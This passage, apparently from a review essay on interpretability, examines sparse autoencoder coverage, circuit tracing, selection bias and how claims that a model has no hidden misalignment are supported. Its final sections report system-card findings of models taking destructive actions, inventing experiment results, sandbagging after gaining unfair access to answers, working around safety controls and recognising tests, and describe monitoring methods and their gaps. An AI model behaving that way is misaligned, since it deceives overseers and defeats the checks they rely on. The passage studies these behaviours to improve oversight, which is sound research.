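If the trained network beats all 19 random copies, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If it beats the only copy tested, p is 1/2, which is negligible evidence. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test against random networks to probes, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

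They call this test "a very low bar". A method can pass it and still give only one of many explanations that fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind does not solve it.

### Planted features

Artificial data solves the problem of the missing list, because researchers choose the features themselves. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated activations with 768 dimensions by adding up about 60 directions at a time from a known set. They trained dictionaries on the results and paired each learned direction with a planted one, using the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Recovery is the average over the pairs:

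recovery = average cosine similarity between a learned direction and its planted partner

When all the planted features were equally common, two standard designs did well with a few thousand features and badly with more.

| Planted features | Recovery, ReLU | Recovery, TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Cosine similarity scores should also be compared with a random baseline rather than with zero. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 12,288 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, so a score of 0.18 is only slightly better than chance.

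Recovery also fell when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real networks. Choi and colleagues then tried a slower method, ConSDL, which searches for the best combination of latents for each input instead of relying on an encoder. It recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings they tested, so the failures came from the standard autoencoders, not the data.

It is unclear which of these settings most resembles a real language model, and the choice greatly affects the results, as do the autoencoder's own settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the planted features with 20 latents active per input and 23.4% with 50. All this data is also a sum of a few directions, which is the structure that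 sparse autoencoders assume. A perfect score on planted features therefore gives no reason to expect that a dictionary will find any features of a real network that are not directions.

A recovery score can also be high when coverage is low. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a more realistic artificial set of 16,384 features, some of which can be present only when a more general one is. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents. A perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most common features scores 1.0 because the score averages only matched pairs, yet it covers a quarter of the features. To measure coverage, a researcher would have to count the planted features that closely match a latent and divide by 16,384.

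### Benchmark suites

*SAEBench* combines several tests of real dictionaries. The closest to a measure of coverage is sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept that people have labelled, such as a person's profession or the language of a text:

score = average over concepts of the accuracy of a classifier that may use only k latents

The original version used five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113. Other tests remove latents instead. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased examples, such as only male doctors, and checks whether removing the latents for gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others.

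These tests can only cover concepts that have labelled examples, and Chanin's audit shows that some have more basic faults. The removal tests did badly on artificial data, where one of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. On a real language model, with 500 latents removed at a time, dictionaries scored lower on both removal tests the longer they were trained, as if training made them worse.

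Sparse probing did better, as its scores rose with the recovery of planted features (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87). But the task was often too easy. When probes for single planted features could use 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. On several tests, including one version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each starting point. A developer who ran such a test only once would choose a variant largely by luck.

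Even the better tests need a null baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chanin, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that random baselines matched trained dictionaries on sparse probing, automated descriptions and edits to a model's behaviour. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

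All these measures assume there is a definite set of features to find. If so, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain many of the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random initial weights. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. ReLU autoencoders shared more features than ones with the newer TopK design, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

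Agreement between runs is still informative. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, the methods whose runs agreed most also recovered the most planted features (the correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations). But two runs can agree because they contain the same error. Feature absorption, for example, lowers the training loss in every run, so a latent for words starting with S could fail to activate on "short" every time.

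The latents that fail to reappear may matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a close match in another run. Stable latents carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

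Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable latents filled the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, so these latents were not just noise, but each run divided a subspace differently. Suppose part of a network's activity fills a three-dimensional space, and one run places a latent along each of three perpendicular axes. Another run might place a latent midway between them, with a cosine similarity of 1/√3 (about 0.58) to each. Researchers often require 0.7 for a match, so they would count this latent as new, even if both runs had captured the same space.

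### Is there a standard set of units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) say that a definitive set of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be divided into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

One test of completeness, run mainly on GPT-2, inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised the error carried information it already represented. Both kinds occurred, and the first kind shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

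Researchers tested whether latents were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder often split latents into parts that made sense. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The penalty on active latents encourages latents that combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can reconstruct the objects perfectly either with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, or with nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". The first dictionary uses two latents for each object, while the second uses only one.

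Which dictionary scores higher on coverage depends on the list of features used to test it. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for each of three colors and three shapes, and another has a latent for each of the nine combinations, all equally common. The "blue square" latent detects "blue" with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, while the "blue" latent detects "blue square" with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 0.5 in both cases. By Karvonen and colleagues' formula, each dictionary has a coverage of 1 on the list that matches its latents and 0.5 on the other list.

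Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They proved that if activations really are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and the inputs are varied enough, no other equally economical description exists. Any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also proved that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still recover the most common ones, provided its sparsity is set correctly. Their guarantee covers a feature i if

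frequency of i ≥ C × (total frequency of all features that are rarer than the m most common)

where m is the number of latents and C is a constant.

The proofs do not show that real networks have such features, so Peng and colleagues tested what would follow if they did. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

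They also answered part of the case against atomic features. A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as dictionaries grew, as expected if the general feature were splitting, but improved again in the largest ones. When the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest, accuracy no longer dipped. This suggests that some splitting results from too strict a limit on active latents, the same pressure that favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

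Peng and colleagues' results are more compatible with Paulo and Belrose's than they appear. The persistent features tended to be common, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable ones were mostly rare. A network could have a core of common features that most dictionaries find and a long tail of rare features that each dictionary samples or divides differently. Coverage of the core could then be high and fairly well defined, while coverage of the tail would remain unknown.

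### Estimating the number of unseen features

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake. The method seems well suited to dictionaries trained from different random starts.

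As an illustration, suppose two dictionaries have 10,000 latents each, and 3,000 latents in one have a match in the other. The estimated number of features is

10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000 ≈ 33,000

Each dictionary would then cover about 30% of the features, and the 17,000 different latents in the two together would cover about half.

The method assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, which is false for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the network has 60,000 features, 10,000 common and 50,000 rare, and each run has a 50% chance of finding a given common feature and a 10% chance of finding a given rare one.

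| | Common features | Rare features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the network | 10,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Found by each run | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Found by both runs | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 |

The runs produce the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 33,000, little more than half the true number. Both runs tend to find the same common features, which makes the overlap look like good coverage. If the network also had a million features that no sparse autoencoder could find, the estimate would not change.

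Arbitrary splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose the network has only 4,400 features. Both runs represent the same 3,000 features with one latent each and split each of the other 1,400 among five latents. The runs split them differently, so none of those latents match. Each dictionary again has 10,000 latents, of which 3,000 match. The estimate is 33,000 features, more than seven times too high, which implies 30% coverage even though both runs have captured every feature.

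Both errors can occur together, and the number of matches is not enough to determine which is larger. That number also depends on the method. In dictionaries of 12,288 latents for an image model, Choi and colleagues counted about 4,000 latents that reappeared across runs with a ReLU autoencoder and about 9,000 with ConSDL. With these counts, the capture-recapture formula would give estimates of roughly 38,000 and 17,000 features for the same network. The two methods also divided concepts differently. One ReLU latent for beer bottles corresponded to five ConSDL latents, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Training more dictionaries with either method would make its estimate more precise, but would not show whether beer bottles should count as one feature or five.

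## Are circuits studied mainly where they are easy to find?

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network arrives at an answer, which a list of latents does not explain. They usually choose a task first, so the mechanisms they find depend on that choice.

### The tasks that made circuits known

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". They traced the answer to 26 heads, which work in roughly three stages:

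1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The task is convenient to study. It has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, so researchers can measure performance by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". They can generate thousands of similar sentences from a template and change one name to see which heads' outputs change. They can also guess a plausible algorithm before they look inside the model. Greater-than, another standard task, has the same advantages. In it, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

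Most uses of language models lack these advantages. If someone asks a model to improve a cover letter, there is no single right next word and no obvious algorithm to look for.

Researchers still rely on the convenient tasks when they test new methods. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, which cut the number of heads needed to account for 90% of the traced effects by a factor of 3.4. The test used ten graphs from indirect object identification, greater-than and two other simple tasks. MIB, a circuit-discovery benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A method that does well on MIB may still fail on behaviour that is harder to score.

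A narrow template can also hide a mistake. Researchers first thought that GPT-2 small tracked each name's position in the sentence. A later analysis with sparse autoencoders found that it instead tracks whether a name comes before or after the word "and".

### Streetlights and multiple tests

Sharkey and colleagues criticise "Streetlight Interpretability", the habit of picking behaviours for which researchers expect a neat circuit. Researchers who do this will find neat circuits even if most of the network's behaviour has none. Failed searches rarely correct the impression that neat circuits are common, because a researcher who finds nothing clear can move on to another task.

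Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in 2023 to early work on image networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had presented groups of neurons that seemed to be wired together sensibly, for example to detect curves. Casper argued that a network contains a huge number of possible groups, and that the team had picked a few without correcting for how many it could have picked.

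The dead salmon's brain scan had the same problem. If 1% of small groups of connected neurons look like a sensible circuit by coincidence, a researcher who looks through 2,000 groups has about 20 false circuits to choose from. A standard correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, which would lower a 5% threshold to 0.0025%. It is hard to apply here because nobody knows how often a meaningless group of neurons would look sensible to a person. A more practical remedy is to treat a sensible-looking group as a hypothesis and test it with experiments that weren't used to choose it. Casper accepted that a detailed follow-up on curve detectors had left little room for doubt about how they worked, but that follow-up supports only the curve circuit, not the other groups.

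He made the same criticism of research on language models. The best-known papers did not explain how they had chosen their tasks, so readers could not tell how many others the researchers had tried. The tasks also had solutions that a person could easily work out, whereas engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. Finally, he cited work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks to perform tasks just by deleting connections. A researcher who searches for a subnetwork that performs a task may therefore create one instead of discovering one that the full network uses.

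### The case for starting with simple tasks

A new method is easiest to check where the right answer is already known. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had explained in 2023 by other means. The method recovered interesting structure, but there were hints that it divides up the computation differently from the 2023 account. Goodfire could notice this only because it had that account to compare with.

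Simple tasks can also reveal errors in labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could run them all and see exactly when each latent was active. From example texts, they had thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes in labels for refusal latents would be harder to catch.

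This is a good reason to begin with simple tasks, but circuits for other behaviour may not be as simple. The addition example also suggests that labels elsewhere are less reliable than they look.

### When does a circuit explain a behaviour?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well on its own as the full model does.
- **Completeness:** removing any group of the circuit's components has about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model.
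- **Minimality:** every component in the circuit makes a difference, at least once certain others are gone.

In an invented example, a model scores 4 on a task. Component A can supply the answer, and B supplies it if A is missing. C has nothing to do with the task.

| Proposed circuit | Circuit's score | Circuit's score without A | Full model's score without A | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
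| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | Faithful and minimal |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 | All three |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 | Faithful and complete |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but a researcher who relied on it would wrongly predict that the model fails without A. B counts as part of a minimal circuit because removing it matters once A is gone. GPT-2 small has backup heads like B, which copy the name when researchers remove the heads that usually copy it.

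The published circuit for indirect object identification reached 87% of the full model's score. Completeness is harder to test, because the circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million groups and researchers can try only some of them. Wang and colleagues reported that their tests supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

The scores also depend on what replaces a removed component's output. The replacement could be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. Suppose the full model scores 4, with 2.4 coming from the circuit and 1.6 from a component outside it. The outside component contributes 1.6 on every prompt in the task but averages 0.4 on ordinary text.

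| Replacement for the outside component | Circuit's score | Share of the full model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.4 | 60% |
| Its average on ordinary text | 2.8 | 70% |
| Its average on the task's prompts | 4.0 | 100% |

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on what replaces the activations outside it. If the replacement is an average over the task's prompts, the circuit has to account only for what differs between those prompts, since the average already supplies what they share. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the scores reflect researchers' methods as well as the circuits. A researcher who tried several replacements and reported only the one with the best score would add another selection effect.

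### How Anthropic traces a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues developed a method that starts from a single prompt instead of a task with many examples, so it can in principle be used on any text:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the model's MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
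3. For the chosen prompt, they add back the reconstruction errors and fix the attention patterns, which specify how much each head reads from each earlier token, at their original values. This gives a local replacement model.
4. They draw an attribution graph, with nodes for the tokens, the active latents, the errors and the output. The strength of a connection from a latent is its activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt.
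5. They remove the least influential nodes, then group and label the rest by hand.
6. They change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The replacement model is only a rough substitute. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a random sample of prompts. The sample included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not cover the original's mistakes or its most confident correct predictions.

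The local replacement model gives the same output as the original model because the added errors make up every difference, though *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the input in question. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right, which is why the experiments in the last step matter.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas latents through Texas latents to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt.

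### Error nodes

An error node stands for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. It feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one example, Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If so, circuit tracing is least informative on strange inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

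Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness criterion for circuits) is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes.

The replacement score falls quickly as explanations get longer. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error, the completeness score is 0.9 whatever the length. For a chain of n links,

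replacement score = 0.9^n

which is 0.81 for two links and 0.59 for five. This helps to explain a comparison that Ameisen and colleagues made on one prompt. Their cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths, with an average of 2.3 links against 3.7 on another prompt.

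A shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents in the first layer. If the original model passes the concept from layer to layer, the cross-layer transcoder's graph omits this.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changing a latent had the same effects in the local replacement model as in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. In their case studies, they usually tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a latent can have an effect, but it overstates how well the graph predicts the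 effect at a typical layer.

### The missing account of attention

The original graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it, because the method treats attention patterns as given. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that token. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without explaining how the model picked out 1945.

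Ameisen and colleagues report that this made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and that they focused on case studies where attention was not central. The published circuits therefore underrepresent behaviour that depends on where the model attends.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method a few months later. How much a head attends from one token to another depends on a score calculated from the two tokens' activations. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token, and researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. With 100 active latents for each token, there are 10,000 pairs.

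On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" latents. Suppressing those latents on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's answer. But error nodes blocked the next step of the analysis, so the researchers could not fully explain how the model identified the correct answer.

In one surprising example, they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded to a match between "banana" and the stated colour, and others to a mismatch. The model did not seem to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the question. A researcher who had tested only that more obvious hypothesis could have missed this, which is an argument for tracing methods that do not require a hypothesis.

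### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published case studies are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in these cases, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The one-quarter figure is a rough judgement, not a measured rate, and it applies only to prompts the researchers chose to try. They presumably chose prompts they expected to be informative, so the rate on random text could be lower. It could also be higher if most ordinary text needs only simple mechanisms, although readers might not find explanations of those mechanisms satisfying.

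Researchers also select components within each graph. Lindsey and colleagues leave out components they call "boring", such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic, even though the model needs them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. They did measure the effect of automatic pruning, which in one example cut a graph from 236 nodes to 27 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

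In one of the best-known case studies, Haiku wrote rhyming poems and represented a possible rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems. In the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned a word or the transcoder had missed it. The case study therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

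### Newer methods and random samples

By 2026, researchers outside Anthropic could trace attention too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced a sparse replacement for attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that combines this replacement with transcoders to trace both attention and MLP layers in a small Qwen model.

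Others have questioned whether finding circuits requires transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies with ordinary neurons and got similar results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise" and reports that keeping only the most active neurons changed a model's output probabilities much less than using transcoders did. Agreement between methods makes a particular circuit more credible, but it is not evidence that the circuit is typical if the second team studies an example that the first team selected.

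Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, came closer to a fair sample by drawing 100 prompts at random for Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared four ways of training a cross-layer transcoder. Their own design scored best, averaging 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. That replacement score means about 38% of the influence still passed through at least one error node.

To exclude trivial predictions, they also kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly but not too confidently, and the token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The last condition rules out prompts like the one about Aunt Sally, where the model copies a word from earlier in the text. The lack of an explanation for attention is most harmful on these prompts, and the transcoders in this comparison still take attention patterns as given.

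A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a clearer explanation. One of the other designs had the worst reconstruction error of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to the design's larger number of active latents (452 per token, compared with 360 for theirs). More latents give influence more routes around the error nodes, but also leave a person with more to interpret. Neither score measures whether anyone understood the graph, so these results can't show whether the success rate has risen above a quarter. Kamath and colleagues, who removed one of the main obstacles, did not give a new estimate either.

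Lin and colleagues also describe a project by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim that examines randomly chosen nonzero weights in a small model OpenAI trained on Python code. For each weight, the goal is to write a short program that correctly predicts when removing the weight will matter. A failure counts as a result, whereas a researcher looking for a good case study could leave it out. But OpenAI trained this model to have very few nonzero weights so that its circuits would be easier to understand, and the success rate in an ordinary language model could be much lower.

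## What do claims about coverage support, and how could selection be reduced?

A biased sample can still support some claims. How much selection matters depends largely on the full set of things a claim covers.

### Five kinds of claim

Most published claims about the inside of a network take one of these forms:

1. A component or representation exists.
2. A stated share of a random sample is legible.
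3. A method explains a stated share of the variance.
4. A method has found a stated share of a list of concepts.
5. A network contains nothing of a certain kind.

System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, often contain claims of existence. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". One well-supported case is enough for such a claim, so it needs no denominator, but it does not show how often this awareness accompanies the actions.

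A claim about how many components are legible needs to specify the population it covers. When OpenAI wrote that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly", the claim covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, so no sampling was involved. A random sample supports the same kind of conclusion with a margin of error. If 70 of 100 latents drawn at random from a dictionary are legible, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 60% and 78%. That range does not necessarily apply to the network.

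Explained variance is measured against how much the activations vary on a chosen set of texts. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, mostly by reconstructing a single dominant direction. A high figure is therefore weak evidence of how many features the dictionary contains. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators and found that "high reconstruction fidelity can coexist with low dictionary utilization".

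When researchers check a dictionary against a list of concepts, they measure what share of that list it covers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries "recover only 9% of true features" in artificial data, but this measures coverage only of the features the researchers had planted. If a dictionary has features for 60% of London boroughs, that suggests how well it might cover other concepts that are about as common, but not much rarer ones.

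Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of August, states, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Measuring coverage for this claim of absence would require a list of everything in the model that could produce such aims, and nobody can make that list.

### Why claims of absence need the most coverage

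If researchers miss even one component, their claim that a model has no components of a certain kind can be false. The same omission changes a percentage only slightly and doesn't affect a claim that some other component exists.

Suppose a method finds 60% of the features relevant to hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, represented by one such feature. The method reports nothing. If the objective exists, there was a 40% chance of this result, and if it does not, the result was certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the objective exists is now

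(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The search was useful, but a 29% chance of a hidden objective is still worrying. The table gives the chance for other levels of coverage and for a researcher who initially put it at 10%.

| Relevant features the method finds | Probability after a search that finds nothing, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 29% | 4.3% |
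| 90% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The relevant coverage is that of the features being searched for. A dictionary that contains 60% of a list of common concepts might contain only 10% of rare ones, and an objective that affects behaviour only in unusual situations could well be rare. If Olah's conjecture about very rare features is right, the top row may be the realistic one.

An objective represented by several features is easier to find, but only if the method's failures are independent. If the method has a 40% chance of missing each of three features and the failures are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If it misses them for a shared reason, such as because they are active only in rare situations, the chance stays near 40%.

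Repeating a search does not reveal concepts that the method cannot detect. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast in 2025, summarises Nanda's view as being that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. At those rates, three independent attempts would catch a detectable concept 99.9% of the time. No number of attempts would catch the other 10% of concepts, so the overall chance of missing a concept never falls below 10%. In the same interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he does not expect "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

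### How Anthropic supports claims of absence

In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic bases its claim about pervasive misalignment on four arguments, not on interpretability alone. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Anthropic judges that each argument by itself makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

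Combining arguments helps to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of failing to reveal a problem, both will fail 4% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 20% of the time if they are not. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could cause several arguments to fail at once. The report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

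The white-box tests, which look at a model's activations as well as its behaviour, cover a narrower set of cases than the overall claim. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In one transcript, the model wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions indicated that it was inventing the experiment.

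The researchers applied this tool to transcripts that their behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. They found no signs of significant misalignment in the resulting patterns. Because of this choice of transcripts, the tool could help explain suspicious behaviour but was unlikely to reveal deception in a transcript that looked innocent. The findings also can't show how common any pattern is.

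Anthropic used random samples to check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An automated grader scored 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By a common rule, when a random sample of n contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for their rate is about 3/n, which is 0.6% for the first set and 1% for the second. These limits assume the grader detects every case. If it detects 60%, they rise to 1% and 1.7%.

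Such samples are too small to rule out rare behaviour. The same card reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A sample of 500 transcripts has about a 5% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 30,000 transcripts.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is more explicit about how people reviewed the grader's work, so readers can tell which transcripts were read and which were skipped. Anthropic combined all 403 transcripts from the final model's non-biological tests with 597 random transcripts from biological ones. A researcher read the twenty that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. One showed sandbagging-related behaviour: the model had gained unfair access to the answers and submitted a less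 accurate solution to look less suspicious.

Another experiment in that card does not need a list. Anthropic tested whether the model hid information in the wording of its written reasoning, for instance by using a numbered list instead of bullet points as a code. The researchers trained one copy of the underlying model on 9,000 maths transcripts and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. Paraphrasing should destroy most such codes, including ones nobody has thought of, yet the two copies performed about equally well. This supports the claim that an earlier version of the model, when doing mathematics, did not use codes that paraphrasing would erase.

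### When the denominator is unclear

Even a precise percentage can be hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that internal evidence suggests the model considered it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts. In a breakdown by turn, the rate is only 7.6%, counting both spoken and unspoken awareness. These figures could be compatible, since if awareness arose independently in 7% of turns, about 30% of five-turn transcripts would contain at least one instance. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and counting them would raise the rate per turn to 17%.

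Anthropic considered the rate low enough to support, together with its other evidence, a claim of "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". The evidence from sparse autoencoders was narrower than that phrase suggests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same outside source, the researchers had trained the autoencoder on one middle layer of a snapshot of the model.

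cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises similar figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 requires evidence that the awareness affected a specific choice, and a score of 2 to 5 can mean that it was present but had no visible effect. The model may therefore have recognised a test in some of the other 57%. cheema also points out that the card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

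### When legible components are enough

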